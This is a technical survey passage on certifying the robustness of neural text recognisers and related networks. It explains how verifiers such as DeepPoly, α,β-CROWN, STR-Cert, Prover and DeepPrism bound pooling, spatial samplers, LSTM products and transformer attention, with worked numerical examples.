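### Pooling and batch normalisation

The feature extractors also contain max pooling, which passes on the largest of several neighbouring values. If the lower bound of one value exceeds the upper bounds of all the others, that value always wins and the output equals it exactly. Otherwise, DeepPoly takes the value with the highest lower bound as the lower bound of the output, and the highest upper bound as a constant upper bound. If a ranges from 0 to 3 and b from 1 to 2, the result is

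b ≤ max(a, b) ≤ 3

The constant 3 has no connection to the pixels any more, so nothing can cancel against it later.

The pooling layers in the CTC and attention feature extractors compare only two values at a time, so the upper line for ReLU can also bound their output, using max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). Since b − a ranges from −2 to 2, this gives max(a, b) ≤ 0.5a + 0.5b + 1. This bound can reach 3.5, so it is looser on its own, but it still depends on a and b, and through them on the pixels. A verifier could compute both bounds and use whichever helps more.

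Batch normalisation subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation, and then scales and shifts the result. The mean and standard deviation change with the data during training, but they are constants in the finished network, so the layer is linear and needs no approximation.

### What newer verifiers add

DeepPoly computes its bounds only once, whereas the tools that now lead the field start from similar bounds and improve them where a proof fails. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest that ranked seven tools on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN, a descendant of CROWN, won ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

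Optimising the slopes can tighten the bounds. For example, ReLU(x) − 0.5x has a true minimum of 0 when x is between −2 and 2. Replacing ReLU(x) with λx gives a lower bound. With λ = 0 this bound is −0.5x, which can fall to −1, and with λ = 1 it is 0.5x, which can also fall to −1. With λ = 0.5 the two terms cancel and the bound is exactly 0. DeepPoly never uses this slope. α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights.

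**Branch and bound** splits a problem that the bounds cannot settle. The verifier picks a ReLU whose input crosses zero and considers the positive and negative cases separately, since the ReLU is linear in each. If the bounds still fail in one case, it splits again. For the small network above, two splits are enough:

| Case | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | second ReLU alone, at most 2 |
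| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁, at most 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂, at most 2 |

The bound is now the true maximum. Enough splits make a verifier complete for ReLU networks, but each split can double the number of cases. The method is useful when a few well-chosen splits are enough to reach an answer. α,β-CROWN also adds constraints that rule out impossible combinations, and can branch on functions other than ReLU.

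The third gain comes from graphics processors, or GPUs, which can bound many neurons at the same time. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2021) presents GPUPoly, which matches DeepPoly's precision and is much faster on most networks. The exception is networks trained with projected gradient descent, a common form of adversarial training. Shao and colleagues trained their recognisers with this method, so those recognisers might gain less than other networks would.

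STR-Cert uses neither branch and bound nor GPU parallelisation, both of which Shao and colleagues list as future work. The library that computes bounds for α,β-CROWN supports convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks, so a newer verifier may well certify more images on the same recognisers.

### When the sampling positions move too

In the CTC and attention models, the rectification module comes before all these layers. Its warp is a thin-plate spline, modelled on the bending of a thin metal sheet, and the module applies it in three steps:

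1. The localisation network, a small convolutional network, outputs the coordinates of the points along the edges of the word.
2. From these points, the module computes where in the original image to look for each pixel of the straightened one.
3. A sampler computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the original pixels around that position.

The first step uses layers for which bounds already exist. The second step uses a thin-plate spline, which computes the sampling positions by multiplying the predicted coordinates by constant matrices. The matrices are constant because the spline's nonlinear functions depend only on the points' target positions in the straightened image, which are fixed. The sampling positions are therefore linear in the predicted coordinates, and the bounds carry over exactly.

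The difficulty lies in the sampler, which comes from *Spatial Transformer Networks* (2015). If (x, y) is the sampling position and I_{m,n} the original pixel in column m and row n, the new pixel is

R = Σ I_{m,n} · max(0, 1 − |x − m|) · max(0, 1 − |y − n|)

where the sum runs over all pixels. Each weight falls from 1 to 0 as the sampling position moves one pixel away, so at most four pixels contribute. The localisation network reads the perturbed image, so a perturbation changes the weights as well as the pixels.

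Shifts in sampling position can change the output far more than the pixel changes themselves. Suppose a dark pixel of 0.2 sits next to a light one of 0.8, as is common in text, and the sampling position x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 of the way from the dark pixel to the light one. The new pixel is 0.2 + 0.6x, so it ranges from 0.44 to 0.56. It can differ from its midpoint value by 0.06, which is 60 times a perturbation budget of 0.001.

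#### Bounds on the weights

To bound one weight, let p be the horizontal distance x − m, which ranges from l to u. The weight is t = max(0, 1 − |p|). Its graph has four linear pieces: it is 0 up to p = −1, rises to 1 at p = 0, falls to 0 at p = 1, and stays at 0 beyond that. If the range from l to u lies within one piece, t is linear over that range and the bound is exact.

If the range lies to the left of the peak, t is ReLU(1 + p), and if it lies to the right, t is ReLU(1 − p). Substituting 1 + p and 1 − p into the ReLU bounds gives the first two rows of the table, where λ can be any number from 0 to 1.

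When the range contains the peak, Shao and colleagues use the upper line 1 + ap, which passes through the peak, and choose the slope a to keep it above the whole tent. The lower line joins the ends of the part where the tent is above zero, or is 0 if the range extends past both feet.

| Range of p | Lower bound on t | Upper bound on t |
|---|---|---|
| l < −1 < u ≤ 0 (two pieces) | λ(1 + p) | (1 + u)(p − l)/(u − l) |
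| 0 ≤ l < 1 < u (two pieces) | λ(1 − p) | (1 − l)(u − p)/(u − l) |
| −1 ≤ l < 0 < u ≤ 1 (two pieces) | 1 + (2ul − (u + l)p)/(u − l) | 1 + ap, with −1 ≤ a ≤ 1 |
| −1 ≤ l < 0 and u > 1 (three pieces) | (1 + l)(1 − p)/(1 − l) | 1 + ap, with −1/u ≤ a ≤ 1 |
| l < −1 and 0 < u ≤ 1 (three pieces) | (1 − u)(1 + p)/(1 + u) | 1 + ap, with −1 ≤ a ≤ −1/l |
| l < −1 and u > 1 (four pieces) | 0 | 1 + ap, with −1/u ≤ a ≤ −1/l |

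For example, let p range from −0.5 to 1.5, which covers three pieces. The lower line is (1 − p)/3. It meets the tent at p = −0.5, where both equal 0.5, and again at p = 1, where both are 0. The slope a may lie between −2/3 and 1. Shao and colleagues choose the slope that minimises the enclosed area, here −2/3, so

(1 − p)/3 ≤ t ≤ 1 − 2p/3

At p = 0.5, the true weight is 0.5 and the bounds are about 0.17 and 0.67. Interval bounds would be looser, at 0 and 1.

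#### Bounds on the products

The sampler then multiplies two weights and a pixel, all of them uncertain. For two quantities v and w with known ranges, linear bounds on the product follow from the fact that two non-negative numbers have a non-negative product. Both v − l_v and w − l_w are at least 0, and so is u_w − w. Multiplying out (v − l_v)(w − l_w) ≥ 0 and (v − l_v)(u_w − w) ≥ 0 gives

vw ≥ l_w·v + l_v·w − l_v·l_w

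vw ≤ u_w·v + l_v·w − l_v·u_w

The verifier applies these bounds once to the two weights and once more to include the pixel. The error of each bound is at most the width of one range times the width of the other. For a pixel known to within ±0.001 and a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, the maximum error is 0.002 × 0.2 = 0.0004. For two weights that both range from 0.4 to 0.6, it is 0.04, a hundred times as much. LSTM gates raise a similar problem, but their products also contain curved functions.

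Bounding each weight separately causes a further loss. Away from the borders of the image, the weights add up to 1 because the new pixel is an average, but their upper bounds can add up to more. Take a row of white pixels, all with the value 1, and a sampling position p between −0.1 and 0.1. The sampler returns 1 at every position in this range. But the upper bound for the weight of the pixel at 0 is 1 (with a = 0), and the bounds for its two neighbours are (0.1 − p)/2 and (0.1 + p)/2, so the upper bound on the output is 1.1. If the position ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, the same calculation over four pixels gives 1.83.

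A simple remedy would be for the verifier to limit the result to the range of the input values, since an average always lies between the smallest and largest of them. Singh and colleagues do this when they bound the pixels of a rotated image, but Shao and colleagues describe only the sums and products for their sampler. They report that changing the depth of the rectification module had only a marginal effect on the percentage certified, although this does not show how much precision the sampler itself loses.

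### The failed attempt to certify rotation

Shao and colleagues observed in their experiments that a module that straightens text made a recogniser robust to rotation, but they could not prove this robustness for any image.

They used the approach of Singh and colleagues, which computes an interval for each pixel that covers its values as the image rotates through a given range of angles. A pixel near the edge of a letter may change from ink to background and back, so its interval covers nearly all shades of grey. Because the intervals are independent, the region they define also contains images in which each pixel takes its value from a different angle, and most of these look nothing like text.

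Splitting the range of angles helps, because certifying every segment certifies the whole range. Singh and colleagues split the range into n segments and each segment into m parts. They compute pixel intervals for each part, merge these into one box per segment, and run the network verifier on each box. For one handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset and angles from −45 to 65 degrees, this took about 300 segments of about 300 parts each, according to Shao and colleagues. That is about 90,000 interval calculations and 300 verifier runs.

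Both numbers are worse for a text recogniser. STR-Cert takes 49 seconds on average to certify an image with the CTC model, so 300 runs would take about four hours. Each of the 300 segments spans about 0.37 degrees. That rotation moves a pixel at the side of a 28-pixel digit by 0.09 pixels, but it moves one at the end of a 100-pixel text strip by 0.32 pixels. A verifier would therefore need more than three times as many segments to keep the intervals as narrow. Shao and colleagues found no certificate in a reasonable time and estimated that a finer split could take weeks per image. They suggest that rotation needs its own tools.

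### Certificates for geometric changes

Such tools exist for image classifiers. The key is to keep the angle θ as a variable. DeepG, a method from 2019, encloses each pixel between two lines in θ:

Aθ + B ≤ pixel(θ) ≤ A'θ + B'

All the pixels then share the same angle, and effects that depend on it can cancel during backsubstitution. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) describes how DeepG finds the lower line. DeepG computes the pixel's value at sampled angles and fits the line that lies below all the samples with the smallest average gap. The pixel's value may still fall below the line between samples, so DeepG also calculates how fast the gap can change. If the gap is 0.01 at the middle of a segment, changes by at most 0.5 per degree, and the segment extends 0.1 degrees to either side, the gap cannot fall below 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04. Lowering the line by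 0.04 makes it valid for the whole segment, and shorter segments need a smaller correction.

DeepG is slow because it solves an optimisation problem for every pixel. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) also attributes the slowness of early verifiers to the computation needed to describe the region, before the network is even involved. To verify runway detection for landing aircraft, Cohen and colleagues replaced the solver with direct formulas that run on a GPU. They report speed-ups of up to 526 times with equivalent precision.

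Other methods make different trade-offs. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) approximates each pixel's curve with several line segments. This is more precise, but Cohen and colleagues say it scales poorly to large networks. According to *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025), Semantify-NN adds the transformation to the network, with the angle as an input, so that ordinary verifiers can handle it. GeoRobust, from *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023), treats the network as a black box and searches for the worst combination of transformations.

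Cohen and colleagues criticise Semantify-NN for bounding every sine, maximum and absolute value separately, which often makes the final bounds loose. STR-Cert's sampler also bounds one operation at a time. DeepG's remedy does not transfer directly, because DeepG samples a curve that depends on one or a few parameters, while the sampling position in the rectification module depends on all 2,000 pixels through a neural network.

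DeepG and STR-Cert could be combined to certify rotation, though neither group tested this. DeepG's linear bounds would describe the rotated input, and STR-Cert would compute bounds through the rest of the network, with backsubstitution ending at the rotation angle θ.

Results for camera movements suggest that it would not be easy. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) certifies classifiers against changes of perspective, such as when a sign is photographed at an angle. The table gives the percentage of cases certified when the camera turns by up to 5 degrees. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs of objects and animals, and GTSRB consists of photographs of German traffic signs.

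| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (rotation in the image plane) | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch (tilt up or down) | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw (turn left or right) | 25 | 7 | 0 |

The paper takes the zeros as further evidence that the traffic sign networks are not robust. That may be right, but the verifier timed out 178 times on these networks, which leaves their robustness undecided in those cases.

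### A recogniser that ignores quarter turns

Some guarantees need no verifier because they follow from the design of the network. *Embedding Rotation Invariance for Provable Multi-Oriented Scene Text Recognition* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduces RISTER, a recogniser that gives the same output when the image is rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. At other angles this holds only approximately.

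The first of the guarantee's two parts concerns the encoder, which extracts features from an image of 128 × 128 pixels. Its convolutions are built so that rotating the image by a quarter turn rotates the grid of features by the same amount and changes nothing else.

The second part concerns the decoder, which takes a weighted average of the features at each step. The weight of a feature depends on its content and on the characters decoded so far, but not on its position in the grid. A quarter turn only reorders the features, which does not change their weighted average. The first character therefore stays the same and, by induction, so does the rest of the word. At 30 degrees the argument is no longer exact, because the rotated pixels fall between grid points and the image has to be interpolated.

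Ma and colleagues tested the design by replacing parts of it. The table shows the percentage of words read correctly on the IC13 dataset.

| Version | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISTER | 98.4 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| With a CTC decoder | 98.0 | 91.2 | 95.6 | 90.5 |
| With a CTC decoder, trained on rotated images | 97.3 | 93.6 | 97.9 | 93.1 |
| With ordinary convolutions, trained on rotated images | 97.5 | 96.9 | 97.7 | 96.9 |

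Training on rotated images narrows the differences but does not remove them. The CTC decoder breaks the invariance because it reads the features in a fixed order, which a rotation changes.

RISTER's guarantee covers every possible image and needs no extra computation. But it covers only four orientations, and for any single image and any recogniser, running the network four times would check the same property. The hard problem for a verifier is a continuous range of angles, even a small one such as 0 to 5 degrees. RISTER offers no proof for such ranges or for changes to individual pixels.

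Exact invariance also causes errors when orientation carries meaning. In many typefaces, "66" turned upside down is "99", so a network that must give both images the same reading will misread one of them.

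## How are bounds computed through recurrent layers?

In the CTC and attention models, the convolutional features go into an LSTM, which keeps two lists of numbers, the memory c and the output h. At step t, each entry changes as follows:

c_t = σ(f_t) · c_{t−1} + σ(i_t) · tanh(g_t)

h_t = σ(o_t) · tanh(c_t)

Here f_t, i_t, o_t and g_t are weighted sums of the current column of features and the previous output h_{t−1}. The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. The factors σ(f_t), σ(i_t) and σ(o_t) are gates that control how much information is kept, added and passed on.

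The weighted sums are linear, so bounding them loses no precision. The three products are harder to bound because both factors of each vary with the pixels. Two have the form σ(x)·tanh(y), and one has the form σ(x)·y. The LSTM in STR-Cert's CTC model has 64 entries, which makes 192 products per step, or 4,032 over 21 steps.

### From lines to planes

A ReLU has one input, so two lines can enclose its graph. A product has two inputs and its graph is a surface, so the verifier needs two planes:

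A_l·x + B_l·y + C_l ≤ σ(x)·tanh(y) ≤ A_u·x + B_u·y + C_u

The inequalities must hold for every x and y in the box formed by their previously computed ranges. Once the planes are known, backsubstitution works as before.

Valid bounding planes always exist, because horizontal planes at the surface's minimum and maximum heights enclose it. Tight ones are harder to find, because the surface is neither convex nor concave and no formula gives the best plane.

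Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, searched for each plane by gradient descent. To their knowledge, POPQORN was the first method to give robustness guarantees for recurrent networks. It certifies classifiers that read a whole sequence and output one label. For each input, it tries larger and smaller perturbation budgets to find the largest one it can certify.

One test used handwritten digits from MNIST, which the network read in 4, 7 or 14 pieces. For LSTMs with 32 hidden units, the table compares the average certified budget with the average change an attack needed to alter the label.

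| Steps | Certified budget | Change needed by the attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16 |
| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 32 |

The true limit of robustness lies between the two columns. Each row is a separately trained network, so part of the trend could come from differences between the networks. But the attack needed larger changes on the longer sequences while the certified budget halved, which suggests the bounds became looser.

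The method was also slow. On a server with 16 GPUs, 1,000 images took about four hours with 4 steps and a day with 14. Ko and colleagues also tested the method on sequences of pen strokes and on the classification of written questions, perturbing one step at a time to find the strokes and words that the networks were most sensitive to.

### Fitting a plane to samples

STR-Cert takes its LSTM bounds from Prover, a verifier that Ryou, Chen and colleagues describe in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020). Prover replaces the gradient descent with two quick calculations per plane.

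1. It picks random points in the box and uses linear programming to find the plane that lies on or below the surface at all of these points, with the smallest total gap.
2. Since the plane may still rise above the surface between the points, it computes the largest violation exactly and lowers the plane by that amount.

An example with x between 0 and 1 and y between −1 and 1 shows both steps. Five samples are enough here, although Ryou and colleagues used 100. The best plane for these five is −0.176x + 0.381y.

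| Sample (x, y) | Surface σ(x)·tanh(y) | Fitted plane |
|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | −0.381 | −0.381 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| (1, −1) | −0.557 | −0.557 |
| (1, 1) | 0.557 | 0.205 |

The plane fits all the samples but is not a valid lower bound. At (0, −0.5), for example, the plane is at −0.191, above the surface at −0.231.

To find the largest violation, Prover looks at the gap between surface and plane. The gap can reach its minimum only at a corner of the box, at a point on an edge where its slope along the edge is zero, or at an interior point where both slopes are zero. On the left edge, where x = 0, the gap is 0.5·tanh(y) − 0.381y. Its slope is zero where

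1 − tanh²(y) = 0.381/0.5 = 0.762

which gives y = −0.533 and y = 0.533. These are the lowest values on each part of the box:

| Where | Point | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Corners | (0, −1), (0, 1), (1, −1) | 0 |
| Left edge | (0, −0.533) | −0.041 |
| Right edge | (1, −0.852) | −0.006 |
| Bottom edge | (0.565, −1) | −0.005 |

The top edge and the interior have no points with zero slope. The largest violation is therefore 0.041, and lowering the plane by this amount gives a sound bound:

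σ(x)·tanh(y) ≥ −0.176x + 0.381y − 0.041

Changing the sign of y changes the sign of the product, so by symmetry the upper plane is 0.176x + 0.381y + 0.041.

The corrected lower plane lies 0.13 below the surface on average, compared with 0.56 for the best constant bound, −0.557. A verifier could instead bound σ and tanh separately with DeepPoly's lines, then apply the product bounds from the image sampler. The resulting plane would lie 0.27 below the surface on average, so fitting a plane to the whole product halves the gap.

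The other product, σ(x)·y, needs fewer checks. Any interior point with zero slope is a saddle, so the minimum must be at a corner or on an edge where y is constant.

### Combining several planes

With more samples, the fitted plane approaches the one with the smallest average gap. A plane with a larger average gap can be more useful for the proof if it fits closely near one corner of the box and a later calculation depends mostly on values there.

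Prover therefore has a second version that computes five candidates for each plane. One uses samples from the whole box, and the other four each use samples from a triangle made by cutting the box along a diagonal. All five are valid over the entire box, so any weighted average of them is too. This lets Prover adjust the weights by gradient descent until the lower bound on the margin is positive or it has made 100 attempts.

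Ryou and colleagues tested both versions on recordings of spoken digits. The network had two LSTM layers with 32 hidden units each. It processed an average of 14.7 frames per recording and classified 83.6% of the recordings correctly. The version with learned weights certified the most recordings. POPQORN did not scale to these speech networks.

Learning the weights for a text recogniser would take a lot of computation, because Prover repeats the process for every rival label. A CTC model with 21 frames could require a separate search for each of its 861 margins. Shao and colleagues describe the sampling and the offset for their LSTM bounds but mention no learned weights, so Prover's refinement might certify more than their figures show.

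### Cert-RNN and the truncated prism

Cert-RNN (Du and colleagues, 2021) builds on POPQORN but describes the possible values differently. It adopts ideas from DeepZ, a verifier based on zonotopes, according to *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025). A zonotope represents each neuron's value as a central value plus a weighted sum of noise variables that range from −1 to 1. Neurons can share these variables, so some of the uncertainty cancels when the verifier subtracts one neuron from another.

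Cert-RNN uses tangents to enclose sigmoid and tanh more tightly and handles the products case by case. Lin and colleagues report that it gave better results than POPQORN, but they chose Prover as the main baseline for their verifier, DeepPrism, because they consider Prover the most precise and scalable of the earlier methods.

DeepPrism looks at the solid between the two planes, a rectangular prism with slanted ends. The volume of this prism is the area of the box times the distance between the planes at its centre. DeepPrism chooses the planes that minimise

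α · height + (1 − α) · sum

where height is the distance at the centre. To obtain the sum, it measures how far each corner of a plane lies above or below the centre of that plane, and adds up these distances for both planes. The sum stands in for the surface area, which is not linear. Lin and colleagues tried different values of α and settled on 0.674.

They argue that earlier methods lose precision by computing the two planes independently, but solving for the planes separately in their own formula would give the same result. The height is the difference between a term for the upper plane and a term for the lower one, the sum splits in the same way, and each constraint concerns only one plane. Prover also approximately minimises the volume when it minimises the total gap at many samples.

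The sum is new, and it favours flatter planes. On the box from the example, the formula gives a lower plane of about −0.176x + 0.088y − 0.293 before any offset. This plane lies 0.38 below the surface on average, three times as far as Prover's. Flatter planes may still help in a whole network, because backsubstitution multiplies the errors of earlier steps by the slopes of later planes. The paper does not prove that they do, so the evidence for DeepPrism comes from its experiments.

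The next table shows the percentage of MNIST images certified at a budget of 0.012, with one lower and one upper plane per product. RNN-Guard (2023) is another verifier based on zonotopes. All the networks have 32 hidden units per layer.

| Steps | LSTM layers | RNN-Guard | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 40 | 45 | 83 |
| 4 | 2 | 25 | 49 | 68 |
| 4 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 | 14 | 53 |

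For the network in the top row, DeepPrism took 22% longer than Prover and about a third as long as RNN-Guard.

DeepPrism's advantage was much smaller on speech. At the largest disturbance tested on spoken digits, DeepPrism certified 72% and Prover 70%. On Google's dataset of spoken commands, their certified rates never differed by more than two percentage points, although DeepPrism was about 17% faster. Lin and colleagues also found little difference between the two verifiers on MNIST when both combined several planes.

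The published tables also contain signs of copying errors. RNN-Guard has the same five results (51, 39, 27, 11 and 0) on spoken digits and on film reviews, and some runtime columns are identical for different networks. An independent comparison would be useful before anyone relies on the exact figures.

### Why looseness grows with every step

All these verifiers bound an LSTM by unrolling it, treating each step as a new layer, so 21 steps become 21 copies of the same cell. Approximation errors from the first step enter the second through both the memory and the previous output. They widen the ranges there, which forces the verifier to use looser planes.

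A simple model shows how this adds up. Let w_t be the width of the range that the verifier computes for the memory after step t, and suppose that

w_t = r · w_{t−1} + d

where d is the uncertainty that each step adds and r is the share of the old uncertainty that carries over. The forget gate alone would keep r below 1. But the previous output also affects all four weighted sums, and loose planes exaggerate its effect, so r can exceed 1 in the verifier's calculation even if the network itself forgets small disturbances.

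The same model applies to a second LSTM layer, with the width from the first layer replacing d. The table gives the final widths as multiples of d, for invented values of r.

| Steps | r = 0.9, one layer | r = 0.9, two layers | r = 1.2, one layer | r = 1.2, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 7 | 34 | 32 | 248 |
| 21 | 9 | 66 | 225 | 3,705 |

The width levels off if r is below 1, so a longer sequence loosens the bounds only slightly, but it grows exponentially with sequence length if r is above 1. The output h always stays between −1 and 1, which limits its range, but a bound that covers this whole interval gives no information about the image.

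Real bounds are tighter than those in this model because backsubstitution cancels some of the uncertainty, but the number of steps still matters. Lin and colleagues tested two single-layer networks with a perturbation budget of 0.014. Even with the finest division of the box, into 16 rectangles, they certified only 32% of images for the network with 7 steps, compared with 72% for the one with 4.

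### Longer words

The attention decoder runs its LSTM once for each character and once for the end marker, so longer words require more steps. The decoder follows another LSTM, which processes 7 feature columns according to the published layer sizes. The longest chain therefore contains 7 + 4 = 11 LSTM cells for a three-letter word and 7 + 12 = 19 for an 11-letter word.

The CTC model's input images, by contrast, all have the same width, so its LSTM takes the same number of steps for "fly" as for an 11-letter word. But longer words have narrower letters, which leaves fewer frames per letter and less room for label changes that don't alter the decoded word.

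Shao and colleagues give the same explanation for both designs, that precision is lost as text gets longer. This fits the attention decoder well, but the drop they measured for long words with the CTC model probably has other causes too.

### More layers and two directions

In a stack of LSTM layers, each layer takes the outputs of the one below as input. A second layer adds only one cell to the longest chain, since the chain can move up a layer at any step. But the second layer doubles the number of products, and the bounds on its inputs are already loose.

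Many recognisers use bidirectional LSTMs, which combine one LSTM that reads from left to right with another that reads from right to left. Early frames then lose the advantage of depending on only a few cells. With 21 frames, the output at the first frame depends on a single cell in a left-to-right LSTM, but in a bidirectional LSTM it also depends on a chain of 21 cells that starts at the right edge of the image.

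Two bidirectional layers have a longest chain of 42 cells, compared with 22 for two ordinary layers, because the chain can run left to right through the first layer and then right to left through the second.

Shao and colleagues found it infeasible to certify models with more than one LSTM layer in the sequence model, the stage between the convolutional network and the decoder. They expect certifying the stacks of bidirectional layers common in large recognisers to be extremely challenging, if not infeasible, with current methods. They do not report how long the verifier ran on the deeper models or whether it certified any images.

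The limit does not apply to all LSTMs. Besides the two-layer speech network, Ryou and colleagues verified a motion-sensor classifier with four layers of 256 hidden units. That network has 3,072 products per step, 16 times as many as the LSTM in STR-Cert's CTC model, so the number of products alone cannot explain the failure.

Two other differences may matter more. These classifiers output one label for the whole sequence, while certifying a CTC recogniser requires proofs at every frame. The recogniser's LSTM also receives features that have passed through a rectification module and five convolutional layers, each of which may have widened the ranges.

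In Lin and colleagues' results, with the finest division and a budget of 0.014, DeepPrism certified 72% of images for one layer, 96% for two and 83% for three, so the rate does not simply decline with depth here either. Each network was trained separately, and some are evidently easier to certify than others. A text recogniser with two LSTM layers might therefore become certifiable with better planes or different training, but nobody appears to have shown this yet.

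### Avoiding or shortening the unrolled proof

An **invariant** is a statement that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so it holds after any number of steps. For example, suppose the memory starts at 0 and the forget gate never exceeds 0.9 in the perturbation region. The memory then stays between −10 and 10, because each step multiplies it by at most 0.9 and adds at most 1 in magnitude, and 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. Proving this requires checking only one step, however long the sequence is.

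This range is far too wide to prove which label scores highest. One method finds more useful invariants automatically, but according to Ryou and colleagues it works only for simple recurrent networks without gates. Invariants would also be less useful for a text recogniser, which takes a known and fairly small number of steps, than for a network that processes a signal of unlimited length.

Branching keeps the unrolled network but divides the proof into cases with smaller ranges. In the example above, the verifier could treat negative and positive values of y separately and use these lower planes:

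| Case | Lower plane |
|---|---|
| y from −1 to 0 | 0.56y − 0.06 |
| y from 0 to 1 | 0.38y |

The average gap then falls from 0.13 to 0.075. Prover's triangles do not have this effect, because each plane must be valid over the entire box.

The number of cases multiplies with every split, so splitting more than a few of the 4,032 products would take too much computation. Early steps are a natural place to start because a tighter range there also tightens the ranges at all later steps.

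## How are bounds computed through attention?

Bounds for ViTSTR must pass through the attention layers of five transformer blocks, though there is no LSTM to unroll. The attention decoder contains a similar operation, so the same kinds of bounds work for both designs.

### One ViTSTR block, step by step

ViTSTR cuts the 20 × 100 image into 80 patches of 5 × 5 pixels. It multiplies the 25 pixels of each patch by a matrix, which gives 128 numbers per patch. Shao and colleagues treat this step as a convolution, since 128 filters of 5 × 5 pixels that move five pixels at a time compute the same numbers. Adding the position codes shifts both bounds equally, because the codes are constants. Neither step loses precision. The network also places one extra learned vector in front of the patches, which makes 81 positions.

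Self-attention then computes three lists of numbers for each position: a query q, a key k and a value v. All three are linear functions of the position's features. The score of position j for position i is

s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

where d is the length of a query. Softmax turns the 81 scores for position i into weights p_ij that add up to 1, and the output for position i is Σ_j p_ij·v_j. A block runs several such calculations, called heads, side by side.

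| Step in a block | Calculation | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | subtracts the mean of a position's features | exact |
| Queries, keys, values | weighted sums | exact |
| Scores | products of queries and keys | relaxed |
| Weights | softmax | relaxed |
| Output of attention | products of weights and values | relaxed |
| Residual connection | adds the input of a layer to its output | exact |
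| Fully connected layers | weighted sums | exact |
| ReLU | replaces negative numbers with zero | relaxed if the input range crosses zero |

STR-Cert bounds each product with the same planes it uses in the image sampler. The error can be as large as the width of one factor's range times the width of the other's. An attention score sums d products and divides by √d, so its error can reach √d times that amount. With d = 16 and ranges 0.1 wide, the maximum error is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. With ranges 0.2 wide, it is 0.16. In the first block, the widths grow in proportion to the perturbation budget, so doubling the budget quadruples the maximum error.

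Attention involves far more products than the LSTM in the CTC model, which has 4,032 over 21 steps. If the heads divide the 128 features between them, as is usual, each block multiplies 81 × 81 × 128 = 839,808 pairs of query and key entries, and as many pairs of weights and values. But a short formula gives each plane for attention, while Prover has to solve a linear program for each plane of an LSTM product. The chain of approximations is also only five blocks long, whatever the length of the word.

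### Backsubstitution when every position depends on every other

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) derived these product planes in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* and proved that no other planes leave a smaller volume between plane and surface. (Zhouxing Shi, the first author, is not the Shi who introduced CRNN.) Their verifier was, to their knowledge, the first for transformers. It certified networks that classify reviews as positive or negative, against changes to the list of numbers that represents a word.

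Backsubstitution through attention is slow because each position depends on all the others, so the verifier has to keep a matrix of coefficients for every pair of positions. Shi and colleagues therefore compute bounds forwards through the attention layers, expressing each neuron directly in terms of the perturbed words, and use backsubstitution only for the other layers. On small networks trained on Yelp reviews, this took 26 seconds, compared with 144 for backsubstitution through every layer, and certified the same average L∞ radius, 0.136. Computing bounds forwards through every layer took 13 seconds, but the certified radius fell to 0.084.

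The time saved depends on how many positions the attacker can change. Shi and colleagues perturbed one or two words. An L∞ perturbation of an image can change all 80 patches, so the forward calculation has many more variables.

The next table shows the average L∞ budget certified for one word on Yelp. The last column gives the distance to the nearest real word that changes the answer, which is an upper limit on the true robustness.

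| Layers | Interval bounds | Linear bounds | Nearest harmful word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.043 | 0.155 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.013 | 0.161 |
| 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.006 | 0.187 |

Each average covers only ten sentences, but the differences are large. Interval bounds become at least several hundred times weaker with every added layer. Linear bounds become only two or three times weaker per layer, but that is still a serious loss in a network with five blocks.

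### Three ways to bound softmax

Softmax is harder to bound than a product because each weight depends on all the scores. Shi and colleagues split it into an exponential, a reciprocal and a product, and bound them one after another. For a score x between l and u, the exponential satisfies

e^d·(x − d + 1) ≤ e^x ≤ e^l + (e^u − e^l)(x − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the curve, and the lower line touches the curve at d. The midpoint would be a good choice for d, but the sum of the exponentials later becomes a divisor, so the lower line must stay above zero. This requires d < l + 1, and Shi and colleagues use the smaller of (l + u)/2 and l + 0.99. The sum y of the exponentials lies between some positive limits l_y and u_y with midpoint m, and its reciprocal satisfies

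(2m − y)/m² ≤ 1/y ≤ (l_y + u_y − y)/(l_y·u_y)

The product bounds then combine this reciprocal with the exponential of the score in question.

The bounds can become loose when the range of scores is wide. For a score between −1 and 1, the line that bounds the exponential from below is only 0.01 at −1, where the exponential is 0.37. If the verifier uses such lines to compute its lower limit for the sum of exponentials, the upper limit on the sum's reciprocal becomes very large.

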